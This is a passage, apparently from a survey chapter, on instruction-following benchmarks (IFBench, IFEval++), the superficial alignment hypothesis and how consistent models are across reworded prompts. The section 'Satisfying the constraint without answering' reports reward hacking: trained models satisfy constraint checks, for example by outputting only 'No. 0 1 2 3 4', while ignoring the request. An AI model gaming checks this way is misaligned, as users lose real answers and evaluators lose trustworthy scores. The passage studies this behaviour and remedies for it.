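By 2025 some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Developers had also begun using the test to design training data. Nvidia, for instance, generated examples for its Nemotron-4 340B model by combining requests with constraints from IFEval's list. A high score might therefore reflect practice on IFEval's 25 types of constraint more than a general ability to follow constraints.

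*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test this. Its 300 prompts add 58 new types of constraint to real users' requests. One constraint asks for two statements for every question, and another asks for French words at a fixed interval, such as every third or fourth word. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. The table gives the percentage scores of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after different amounts of training.

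| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| SFT and DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning (released model) | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| SFT and DPO, then reinforcement learning on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

After supervised tuning alone, the model scored 52 points lower on IFBench than on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute such gaps to overfitting, in which models learn the familiar constraints too specifically. But they also chose difficult constraints for IFBench, so some of the gap would probably remain even for a model trained on neither set.

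Their experiments with held-out parts of IFEval avoid this problem, because the test stays the same and only the training changes. In one, they trained a model on the same types of constraint with different numbers. For example, the training might use limits of 20 to 40 sentences and the test limits of 1 to 20. This model consistently did worse than one trained on the tested range, while a model trained on a wider range did as well or better. In another experiment, they removed one category of constraint at a time from training. Leaving out length limits or keywords lowered IFEval scores most, while leaving out rules about capital letters or layout had little effect. Transfer to new constraints therefore does occur, but unevenly.

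The last row of the table supports the same conclusion. That model was trained on constraints from IFEval and 29 new types, none of which appear in IFBench, yet its IFBench score rose by 19 points. On constraints about individual words, its score rose from 7.0% to 48.1%.

Scores have risen a good deal since then. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026) listed xAI's Grok 4.20 at 82.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 77.1% and GPT-5.5 at 75.9%. Three Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although one of them, Opus 4.7, was near the top of a broader ranking of model ability. The scores come from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. Declan Jackson, who works there, suggested that laboratories are putting more effort into coding and tool use than into following instructions precisely, and that this skill rarely improves as a by-product. The top score on the company's live leaderboard, *IFBench Benchmark*,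 is now 83.3%, from Grok 4.3. Among recent models with downloadable weights, *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports 73.7% for its own model, 73.6% for a version of DeepSeek V4.1 and 59.9% for GLM-5.3 Flash.

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its overall index because the test no longer separated the leading models well enough. A month earlier, Ai2 had presented it as not yet saturated. New scores are also harder to interpret than those of 2025, because the 58 constraints have been public since July of that year and developers can now train on them or on similar ones. Some developers still keep them out of training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, treats IFBench as held out and reports a gain of 24.7% on it during reinforcement learning.

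The same constraints become much harder to satisfy in combination. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, placed one to three of them at different points in conversations of four to ten user turns, and required the final response to satisfy all of them. They kept only tasks that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 could solve in at most eight attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, solving 48.4% of tasks, and the average over 14 models was 25.1%. The tests did not include newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, so the best current score is probably higher.

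Most models passed only about a third as often with three constraints as with one, a relative drop of roughly 40% for each extra constraint. The length of the conversation made no detectable difference, and models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones. Reasoning before answering raised the pass rate of one model, Qwen3.5 27B, from 22.3% to 37.6%.

Xu, Chen and colleagues also tested instructions that need a judge to assess compliance, such as keeping a certain tone or writing for a particular audience. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on these, ahead of Gemini. Claude's low scores on IFBench may therefore reflect weakness in counting and formatting more than in following instructions generally.

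### Satisfying the constraint without answering

The final column in the last row of the table shows that training on constraints lowered the model's AlpacaEval score from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues print an overtrained model's answer that helps explain the drop. The prompt was a word problem about the most profitable price for potted flowers, with a minimum length and a list of required words. The model kept repeating the required words in bold and did not attempt the problem.

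This is reward hacking, where a model raises its score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. It resembles the behavior Kung and Peng suspected, since the model learns the form of an acceptable answer and neglects the task. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) saw it develop in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they trained on Pyatkin's constraints. The model's IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 43.0%, while its median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5. On two broader tests of instruction following, its scores fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points.

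Released models can also satisfy a prompt's constraints while neglecting the underlying request. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, had judge models rate how well answers to IFBench prompts addressed the underlying request. Among leading models, those that satisfied more constraints tended to get lower ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a full explanation and was rated 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the constraint check but was rated 2.00.

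Some loss of quality is unavoidable. Nobody can write a good summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet, so a low rating for such a summary isn't evidence of hacking. Yoon and colleagues have better evidence of hacking from five models that they trained on constraints. The average share of constraints satisfied rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the average rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Ratings fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model had satisfied the constraint before this training. The constraint cannot account for that loss, because the model had previously satisfied it with a better answer.

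One remedy is to reward the content as well. Goldstein and colleagues built training tasks in which the model drafts a document from an outline, and a judge model checks that each section covers what it should. The answers did not become drastically shorter, and scores on the two broader tests rose by 0.9 and 0.3 points. But the IFBench score rose by only 0.8 points, so the training did little to help the model follow unfamiliar constraints.

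Yoon and colleagues avoid using a judge. They use the model from before reinforcement learning to calculate the probability of an answer given the plain request, without the constraint. An answer that ignores the request, like the five numbers, gets a low probability. Simply rewarding high probability doesn't work, because repetitive text is very predictable. In a trial with a small Qwen model, answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and the rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Their method therefore sets a range for each prompt. The lower limit is the probability of the original model's answer to the full prompt, and the upper limit is the probability of its answer to the plain request. An answer that satisfies a constraint earns a small bonus inside the range, the ordinary reward below it, and nothing above it. Averaged over the same five models, this kept the rating at 4.59 and raised the share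 of constraints satisfied to 34.6%, less than half the gain from rewarding constraints alone.

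## What fine-tuning changes in the model's output

Tuned models carry out many kinds of request that were missing from their instruction data, so some of the ability must already be in the base model. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, the stage that produces the base model. Alignment, meaning any later training that turns the base model into an assistant, then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a forum quarrel, a legal notice or a list of exam questions in the right style, and on this view tuning mainly gets it to keep to the style of a helpful assistant.

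The hypothesis is that fine-tuning adds almost no ability and instead changes the format of the model's responses. If this is true, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant, and LIMA tested this.

### A thousand examples

The training set had 1,000 pairs of requests and answers. The group wrote 200 of these themselves and took the rest from 200 wikiHow articles, 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 50 examples from an academic collection, and 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They wanted varied requests but a uniform tone in the answers, so they threw out forum answers written in the first person, changed wikiHow's "This article" to "The following answer", and began many of their own answers by acknowledging the question. Then they fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on these pairs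 alone.

Crowdworkers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with five others on 300 requests. They judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. LIMA's answer was equal or better in 58% of comparisons with Google Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003, although DaVinci003 had also gone through preference training. LIMA did even better against a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 pairs.

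Some of the smaller experiments are better evidence of where the ability comes from. The 1,000 pairs were all single exchanges. In ten live chats, the model could refer back to earlier turns, but it failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the group added 30 dialogues and trained again, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of replies the group rated excellent rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues are too few to teach conversation from nothing, so they probably brought out an ability the base model already had. Similarly, after the group added six examples with prescribed layouts, the model could write a marketing plan under given headings, though its tuning data contained no marketing plans.

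To find out why such a small set works, Zhou and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on different data and had ChatGPT grade their answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples from each site, Stack Exchange gave better results than wikiHow, where every request is a "how to" question. The greater variety of Stack Exchange's questions may not be the only reason, because the sites differ in other ways too. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the score by 0.5 points. Using up to 16 times as many filtered examples did not raise it further.

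That last result is weaker than it looks. The grading scale reserves a 6 for answers organised with headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and correctness is not a criterion at any level. If more examples had made the model better at arithmetic, the grades could easily have failed to reflect it.

### Comparing the two models token by token

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared a base model with its tuned version on the same text. The tuned model wrote an answer, choosing its most probable token at each step. For each position in that answer, the researchers gave the base model the request and the answer up to that point, then checked where the tuned model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions. They called the position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

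For Llama-2 7B and its chat version, 77.7% of tokens over 1,000 requests were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal, and 7.8% were shifted. The chat version had been through preference training as well as supervised fine-tuning. In two other pairs, where the tuned model had only supervised fine-tuning, similarly few tokens were shifted, between 5% and 7%.

The shifted tokens mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "sorry" and the beginning of "Remember". Words that carried information were mostly unshifted. In one answer about a dog breed, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first, and most details of the dog's weight and length. The two models differed most at the start of an answer. After about five tokens, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

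Lin's group then tried to get the same effect without training by using a system prompt and three worked examples written in an assistant's style. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-2 70B matched or beat their tuned versions on the group's own test of 1,000 requests.

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *NUDGING*, repeated the comparison on larger models and found that base models give their top token a low probability at most of the positions where tuned models differ from them. They used this finding to generate answers with two models. A large base model writes until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, and a small tuned model then supplies a word. The small model contributes only about 10% of the tokens. Averaged over 11 tests, the base version of Llama-2 70B scored 33.8, a tuned 7B model scored 42.5, and the two together scored 57.9, slightly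 above the tuned 70B model's 56.7. With Gemma-2, the combination scored 70.3 and the large tuned model 74.4. Since the combination did much better than the small model alone, much of the knowledge in its answers must have come from the base model.

These experiments are good evidence that a base model needs little guidance to produce an answer. They do not show that the two models behave alike when each generates text on its own, because the base model predicted each token from the tuned model's text up to that point. Almost any language model would continue "Thank you for asking! The" with an answer, but a base model would rarely write that opening itself. Even when given the tuned model's text, the base model's most likely token differed from the tuned model's once every four or five tokens on average.

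A few changed tokens can also matter a great deal. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess. A weak engine may choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but working out which moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) tested the effect of changed tokens by swapping them between Qwen2.5 32B and a version trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The two models gave nearly the same next-token probabilities at more than 98% of positions. On the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, the base model scored 8.2% and the trained model 25.5%. Replacing about 38 tokens in each of the base model's answers, less than 4% of the total, with the trained model's choices raised the score above 25%. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the trained model's answers lowered the score to the base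 model's level. The substituted tokens mostly looked reasonable to a human reader. Although the model was trained with reinforcement learning rather than instruction tuning, the results show that the share of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much a model's abilities have changed.

Supervised fine-tuning also seems to change more tokens than reinforcement learning. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on example answers, its probabilities changed at many more positions, throughout the answer. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applies Lin's categories to tests of reasoning and mathematics and also finds more shifted tokens after supervised fine-tuning, many of them related to formatting. Lin's observation that the differences fade after the opening may therefore hold better for ordinary chat than for training on long worked solutions.

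### Training on answers without requests

If a base model can already match answers to requests, instruction tuning might work without any instructions. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with LIMA's dataset, which by then had 1,030 pairs. They replaced every instruction with an empty string and trained the model only on the responses, a method they call response tuning. This can teach a model what answers look like in general, but not how to match them to requests.

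A judge model compared answers from the response-tuned model and the untuned base model with those of the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning on full instruction-response pairs. Equal quality would give a win rate of 50%. Response-tuned Llama-2 7B won 43.3% of its comparisons, and the untuned base model won 2.4%. For OLMo 7B, an older model from Ai2, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. The OLMo result is more reliable because Ai2 had not deliberately put instruction data into this model's pretraining.

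One possible explanation is that some responses restate the question, so the model could still learn to pair questions with responses. About a tenth of LIMA's responses begin this way. The group had GPT-4 rewrite these responses without the restatement and trained OLMo again. The win rate was 43.3%, almost the same as before.

They also tested more directly whether base models can pair requests with responses. For two random pairs, $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$, they checked whether

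$$p_\theta(y\mid x)>p_\theta(y'\mid x),$$

that is, whether the model gives the right response a higher probability than a response to some other request. Guessing would be right half the time. The base version of Llama-2 7B was right for 80.4% of pairs and the instruction-tuned version for 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Tuning did not improve this ability at all.

A model can pass this test and still not answer, because both probabilities may be tiny. Suppose that after "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" a base model assigns a probability of 60% to another request, 0.3% to a tiramisu recipe, and 0.001% to advice about tax returns. The recipe is 300 times as likely as the tax advice, but the model usually writes another request. Now suppose that response tuning makes all answer-like text 1,000 times as likely relative to everything else. The proportions become 60 to 300 to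 1, so the recipe is now the most likely of the three. The training did not need to teach the model that recipes go with requests for recipes.

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, got similar results with four newer base models and three datasets. Human raters found 94% to 99% of the untuned models' answers unacceptable. After response tuning, this fell to between 2% and 18%, depending on the model and data, compared with 1% to 14% after ordinary instruction tuning. When they tested prompting instead of tuning, base models scored about the same with only the answers from Lin's worked examples as with both the requests and the answers.

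Training on requests paired with answers still improves how well a model follows requests, compared with training on answers alone (response tuning). On InFoBench, which breaks each request into separate requirements, Llama 3.1 8B met 36% of them untuned, 69% after response tuning and 77% after instruction tuning. One request asked for exam questions about thermodynamics, each followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas, while the instruction-tuned model did exactly as asked.

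The difference was larger for some models when they had to decide which requests to refuse. An and colleagues mixed 500 refusals, without the requests that prompted them, into 1,000 of Alpaca's responses. Gemma-2 9B then refused 88% of unsafe requests, compared with 92% when it was trained on the requests too. Mistral 7B refused only 49%, compared with 89%. Pretraining teaches a model enough to produce a relevant answer, but fine control over which kind of response to give still seems to depend on seeing requests and answers together.

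### Training on one kind of task

Response tuning still gives the model good examples of answers to many kinds of request. Hewitt and colleagues removed that variety by training on requests and responses from only one kind of task. The datasets were small: 571 poems, each requested by title, 374 requests for Python code, and 1,000 examples each of school mathematics problems, recipes and chess games. The table gives percentage win rates against the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

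| Training data | Llama-2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| LIMA's responses without requests | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| School mathematics | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Python code | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

Models trained on any one of these tasks except chess could answer general requests, although clearly less well than a model trained on varied data. When asked how the US states got their names, the model trained on poems answered in ordinary prose. The model trained on chess nearly always responded with a chess game. The researchers suspect this is partly because games begin with one of very few moves, which makes the opening of the response almost certain.

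The style of the training data carried over to new requests much less than the habit of answering did. The group measured this for the model trained on mathematics by comparing each new request with those in its training set. Requests that closely resembled the training problems got answers in the dataset's notation. Most other requests got ordinary answers that ended with a line of four hash marks and a number, the dataset's format for results.

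Narrow training can make a model behave consistently across a broad range of tasks without making its style consistent. Developers who want a model to write in a particular voice everywhere should not expect to achieve this by training on that voice in one type of task. Hewitt's group also argues that, for safety, developers should test a model tuned for a single purpose as a general chatbot, because it may behave like one on other requests.

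Since such different kinds of training all produce instruction following, the change they have in common might be simple. To test this, the group wrote three rules by hand and used them to adjust an untuned Llama-2 7B. Each rule adds to or subtracts from the score of certain tokens, and the scores become a second probability distribution, which they multiply with the model's own:

$$p(w\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\,p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

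Here $w$ is a possible next token, $x$ is the text so far, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results to add up to one. Adding $s$ to a token's score multiplies its probability by $e^s$ before rescaling.

One rule raises the end token's score as the response gets longer. By 100 tokens the score has risen by 6, which multiplies the token's probability by about 400. Another rule lowers the score of every token already used in the response by 1.5, which cuts its probability to about a fifth. The last rule changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. For example, it makes "I" about 150 times less likely, because base models often used the word to begin a mistaken refusal, and it makes list markers, line breaks and exclamation marks nearly three times as likely.

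With all three rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned version, about as many as the best single-task model. Removing the rule about ending lowered this to 10.4%, removing the one about repetition to 14.3%, and removing the fixed changes to 16.3%. None of the rules depends on the content of the request, so the content of the answers must come from the base model. But many of the answers were poor. The paper includes three that were not picked for quality, and the researchers consider only one of them really good. Simple changes are enough to make the model attempt an answer, but its win rate is still far below the 50% that would put it level with the instruction-tuned version.

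### More examples and better reasoning

The comparisons with LIMA and the win rates in Hewitt's experiments depend on a judge's overall preference between two answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, instead used tests with definite answers. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA copy scored 14.7% and the GSM8K copy scored 46.5%. On questions that require several steps of reasoning about facts, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 task-specific examples scored 36%, compared with 21% for one fine-tuned on LIMA.

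When GPT-4o judged the mathematics answers using LIMA's comparison prompt, it preferred the chat-trained model's answers in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics-trained model's in 0.24%. It evidently favored chatty explanations even when the result was wrong. This is a serious problem for the early evidence, since a small set of training examples can look sufficient just because the judge is measuring style.

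Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting mistakes fell quickly and had largely levelled off after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Mistakes in reasoning continued to fall up to the full training set of 7,500 problems. Across mathematics, coding, multi-step questions and instruction following, the score $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

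$$P\propto D^{1/b},$$

where $b$ depends on the model and task. If $b$ were 5, for instance, doubling the data would raise the score by about 15%. They conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

Their results are strong evidence against the prediction that a few examples are enough, but weaker evidence against the claim that ability comes from pretraining. An and colleagues tested an untuned Llama 3.1 8B, a close successor of the model used here, on GSM8K with eight worked examples in the prompt, and it scored 55.7%. Much of the improvement from 14.7% to 46.5% may therefore have come from skill that the base model already had but LIMA's examples failed to bring out. Instruction tuning also does not reliably add to such skill. The average score of Llama 3.1 8B on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 59.9 to 56.2 after tuning on Alpaca's data.

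The claim about knowledge has exceptions. Raghavendra's group trained models on news events from after Llama 3's pretraining data ended, and the models could learn these facts. A model first tuned on multi-step questions learned and used the facts better than the base model did.

### Separating style from the rest

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of a tuned model's improvement is superficial. A language model's inner layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, $h$, and its last layer multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$ to score each possible next token. The researchers kept a base model's inner layers fixed and trained only a change to $W$, to bring the model's probabilities as close as possible to the tuned model's. They call any improvement that this change can reproduce superficial,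 because the model still processes the text as before and only its final choice of tokens differs.

In tests on two sizes of Llama-2, changing the base model's last layer reproduced all of the chat version's improvement in avoiding toxic and harmful answers. It reproduced 78% of the improvement in truthfulness on average, but only 58% in mathematics. On the GSM8K mathematics benchmark, the 7B base model scored 3.7%, the version with the new last layer 14.0%, and the chat model 23.0%. The base model trained on LIMA's examples scored only 5.8%.

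One problem asks for the total price of some pastries. The base model added the three prices per dozen. With the new last layer, it set out the steps like the chat model and correctly worked out $204, $160 and $330, but gave their sum as $894 instead of $694. The chat model got the sum right. In this case the orderly layout helped the model reach the right intermediate results, so style and reasoning are not cleanly separable. The new last layer best reproduced the first ten or so tokens of an answer, where the base and chat models also differ most, which agrees with Lin's findings.

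The remaining gap shows that training changed more than the style of these chat models' output. It cannot show how much of this is due to instruction tuning, because the models were also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Using the last layer as the boundary is also debatable, since a change deeper in the model could be just as simple, yet this method could not capture it.

### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

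These disagreements are partly about words, since the original hypothesis does not define "capabilities" or "formats". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace both terms with something measurable, the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a given score. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, they define

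$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\},$$

where $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model. Without a model, a program that solves school mathematics problems would presumably have to be very long, because it would need to handle both language and calculation. The hypothesis becomes the claim that, for many such tasks, a pretrained model makes a short program enough.

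Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the group looked for short programs and treated the lengths of the best ones as upper limits. A program may contain a prompt, examples for fine-tuning the model, or the values of a small set of extra parameters. The group compressed prompts and examples where possible and counted everything except standard software libraries, so LIMA's small dataset and Lin's prompt can be compared by length. Prompts were best for the shortest programs, fine-tuning on examples for medium lengths, and extra parameters for the longest.

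Some very short programs worked well. One of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the base version of Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without a program, none of the three base models tested scored above 29.6%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised Olmo's score to 78.4%, and it was difficult to improve on that even with much larger programs. A smaller model, SmolLM3, needed about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score.

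The definition is consistent with the finding that more examples continue to help, because a higher target score can require a longer program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues can also use it to answer Chen's group. Training only the last layer of Olmo 3 7B produced programs that were neither short nor accurate, so the mathematics that this method failed to reproduce may still be easy to bring out by another method.

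The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 600 kilobytes to reach its best score on GSM8K, and one of about 3 megabytes on IFEval. After full post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little further difference. The best scores also rose. SmolLM3's went from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. The post-training data included the training sets for both tests, which may explain part of the improvement.

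This version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend than LIMA's, partly because it claims less. It sets no limit on how long a "short" program can be. It also drops the idea that fine-tuning changes only format, since 545 bytes can hold an instruction about layout or a hint about how to solve a problem. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) adds that the type of training does not determine whether a model learns a new behavior. Supervised examples may only make a behavior the model could already produce more likely, but if they are good enough, they may also teach it one it would not have produced on its own.

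Pretraining supplies most of a model's abilities, including the ability to match an answer to a request, and a little training or a good prompt is often enough to bring them out. The hypothesis holds up to that extent, but fine-tuning teaches more than format, since skill at particular tasks keeps improving long after the format is right. This helps explain why recipes such as Rufus-Air use millions of examples, although a model needs far fewer to learn what an answer should look like.

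## Whether the same request in other words gets the same answer

Fine-tuning trains a model to answer requests, but the training data contains only some of the ways people phrase them. Researchers test consistency by rewording a request and either comparing the answers or checking whether each is correct. The results depend a good deal on which method they use, whether they look at an answer's content or its format, and how they score it.

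### Familiar and unfamiliar instructions

In an early test, *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) gave five models from the Flan-T5, T0 and Alpaca families both new instructions and instructions of the same general type from each model's own training data. Thirty-six graduate students in language processing wrote the 319 new instructions for two collections of academic tests, MMLU and part of BIG-bench (a varied set of reasoning and classification tasks).

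The new instructions lowered average accuracy for all five models, by between 2.2 and 5.6 percentage points. Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters fell from 61.4% to 59.2%. Its accuracy also varied more from one instruction to another, with the standard deviation rising from 2.1 to 5.2 points. Two people who described the same task in their own words could therefore get noticeably different accuracy from the same model.

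Accuracy fell much more on some tasks than on others. Alpaca 7B's accuracy at picking one of several categories fell by nearly half, from 32.1% to 16.4%. On MMLU, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for four of the five models. Sun and colleagues suggest that MMLU accuracy changed so little because the students' instructions for multiple-choice questions were close to those in the training data. Consistent with this, Flan-T5's internal representations of the new and familiar instructions were more alike for MMLU than for BIG-bench.

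In a further experiment on seven BIG-bench datasets, the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 did better on average with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one. Both tasks called for the same form of answer, such as a choice between labels. This result fits Kung and Peng's suspicion that early tuned models learned the format of answers more than the meaning of instructions.

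However, the familiar and new instructions differed in more than wording. The familiar ones were general enough to fit any task of a given type, whereas most of the new ones, which students wrote, were for one particular task. The models were also small by current standards. Within the Flan-T5 family, the gap did not shrink between 80 million and 11 billion parameters, but this may not hold for much larger models.

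Tuned models may still be less sensitive to wording than untuned ones. Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, gave nine models reworded prompts for ten kinds of task and measured the distance in meaning between the responses. The average distance was 0.422 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.453 for the chat version of Llama-2 7B, compared with 0.635 for GPT-2 Large and 0.650 for GPT-Neo, both base models. But the base models are also older and much smaller, and the study did not compare any tuned model with its own base version. The difference could come from size or better pretraining as easily as from instruction tuning.

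### Ten versions of each prompt

IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, has only one version of each prompt. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that models can score high on it and still be very inconsistent. They first took 48 of its prompts that set a length and tried each with "at least", "at most" and "around" combined with every word count from 50 to 800 in steps of 10. The results for Qwen3 8B fluctuated. Changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many cases fail, although the new limit is easier to meet.

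They then built IFEval++, which has 541 cases, one for each IFEval prompt. Each case contains the original prompt and nine variants, three of each of these kinds:

- **Rephrasing** changes the words and keeps the request the same.
- **Distractor addition** appends another instruction that is compatible with the original ones. The score ignores whether the model follows it.
- **Reconfiguration** changes a detail of the requirement, such as the number of words, or sets the same requirement for a different task.

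One original prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about how to sleep well. A rephrased version asks for a "blog-style article" of the same length. A second variant also asks for a blank line between paragraphs, and a third changes the length to around 450 words.

The main score, reliable@$k$, counts a case only if the model passes all $k$ of its prompts. With $N$ cases, and $s_{ij}$ equal to 1 if the model passes prompt $j$ of case $i$ and 0 if it fails, the score is

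$$\text{reliable@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{k}s_{ij}.$$

A single failure makes the product zero. With $k=1$ and only the original prompts, the score is ordinary accuracy.

Reliable@$k$ differs from measures that count agreement whether or not the answers are right. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) uses one called PC@$k$, the share of answers to $k$ paraphrases that match the most common answer. If a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia in four wordings out of five and Sydney in the other, PC@5 is 80% and reliable@5 is zero. A high reliable@$k$ requires a model to be both accurate and consistent, which is closer to what users need. But when the score is low, it is harder to tell which of the two is missing.

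Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, always taking the most probable token to keep random sampling from affecting the results. GPT-5 scored best, but its score fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% when it had to pass all ten versions of a prompt, including the original. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 61.6% to 27.9%. In 17.5% of cases, GPT-5 passed the original prompt but failed at least one variant.

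Part of this fall is expected, because even a very accurate model is likely to fail at least once in ten attempts. If a model passes each prompt with probability $a$ and its failures are independent, it passes all ten with probability $a^{10}$. At the other extreme, if a model fails every version of some cases and no version of the rest, reliable@10 equals its accuracy. The table compares the measured scores with the result for independent failures, calculated from accuracy on the original prompts. All figures are percentages.

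| Model | Original prompt | All ten, if failures were independent | All ten, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 66 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 44 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3 | 18 | 61.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | under 1 | 27.9 |

All four models did much better than they would have if their failures were independent, so their failures cluster in certain cases. Some requirements are probably hard for a model and others easy, whatever the wording. The calculation assumes that the variants are as easy as the originals. If the extra instructions make them harder, the figures expected from independent failures should be even lower, which would strengthen the evidence for clustering.

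*FormInv* found a similar result in mathematics. It tested nine models on problems in about six wordings each, and the share of problems that a model solved consistently ranged from 50% to 82%. Most of this difference arose because a less accurate model is more likely to fail at least one wording. Consistency was only about 9 points higher than it would be if failures were independent, so failures clustered less than in IFEval++. A low score on such a test can therefore mean that a model is sensitive to wording or just that it makes many mistakes.

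Accuracy on the original prompts does not fully determine a model's score on all ten, though. Among the 26 models with downloadable weights, Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th on the original prompts but 7th on all ten. Llama 3.3 70B scored 71.0% on all ten and Llama 3.1 70B scored 57.1%, although the two are the same size. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that the training method matters.

Only the rephrased prompts strictly measure consistency across wordings, since the other variants ask for something slightly different. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of cases, 5.5 points below its score on the original alone. It scored 88.7% when the three reconfigured prompts replaced the rephrasings, and 86.5% when the three distractors did. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 48.4% with the rephrasings, about 13 points below its accuracy. Rewording alone therefore causes fairly few failures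 for GPT-5, and the headline drop of 17.5 points overstates its sensitivity to wording.

It is hard to predict which prompts a model will fail. Dong and colleagues had Qwen3 8B rate its own chance of success from 0 to 9, then measured how well the ratings separated the prompts it passed from those it failed, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ratings scored 0.549, barely better than guessing. A measure of how predictable the prompt's text was to the model scored 0.497, no better than guessing. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state just before it answered scored 0.757, which is better but still far from dependable.

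The models were capable of answering many of the prompts they failed. Reliable@10 rose steeply when each model sampled several answers per prompt and a program picked one that passed. With only three answers per prompt, Qwen3 8B overtook Llama 3.3 70B with one. More reasoning before the answer usually helped too, especially for GPT-5 mini, but it made Qwen3 32B less reliable.

Like IFEval, the test does not measure whether the content of an answer is right. Some of its variants may also be flawed, because one language model wrote them and another checked them. The checker caught 898 of 900 deliberately flawed prompts, but reliable@10 is very sensitive to any flawed variants it missed. If 1% of the variants, scattered at random, were impossible to satisfy, nearly 9% of the cases would be impossible to pass.

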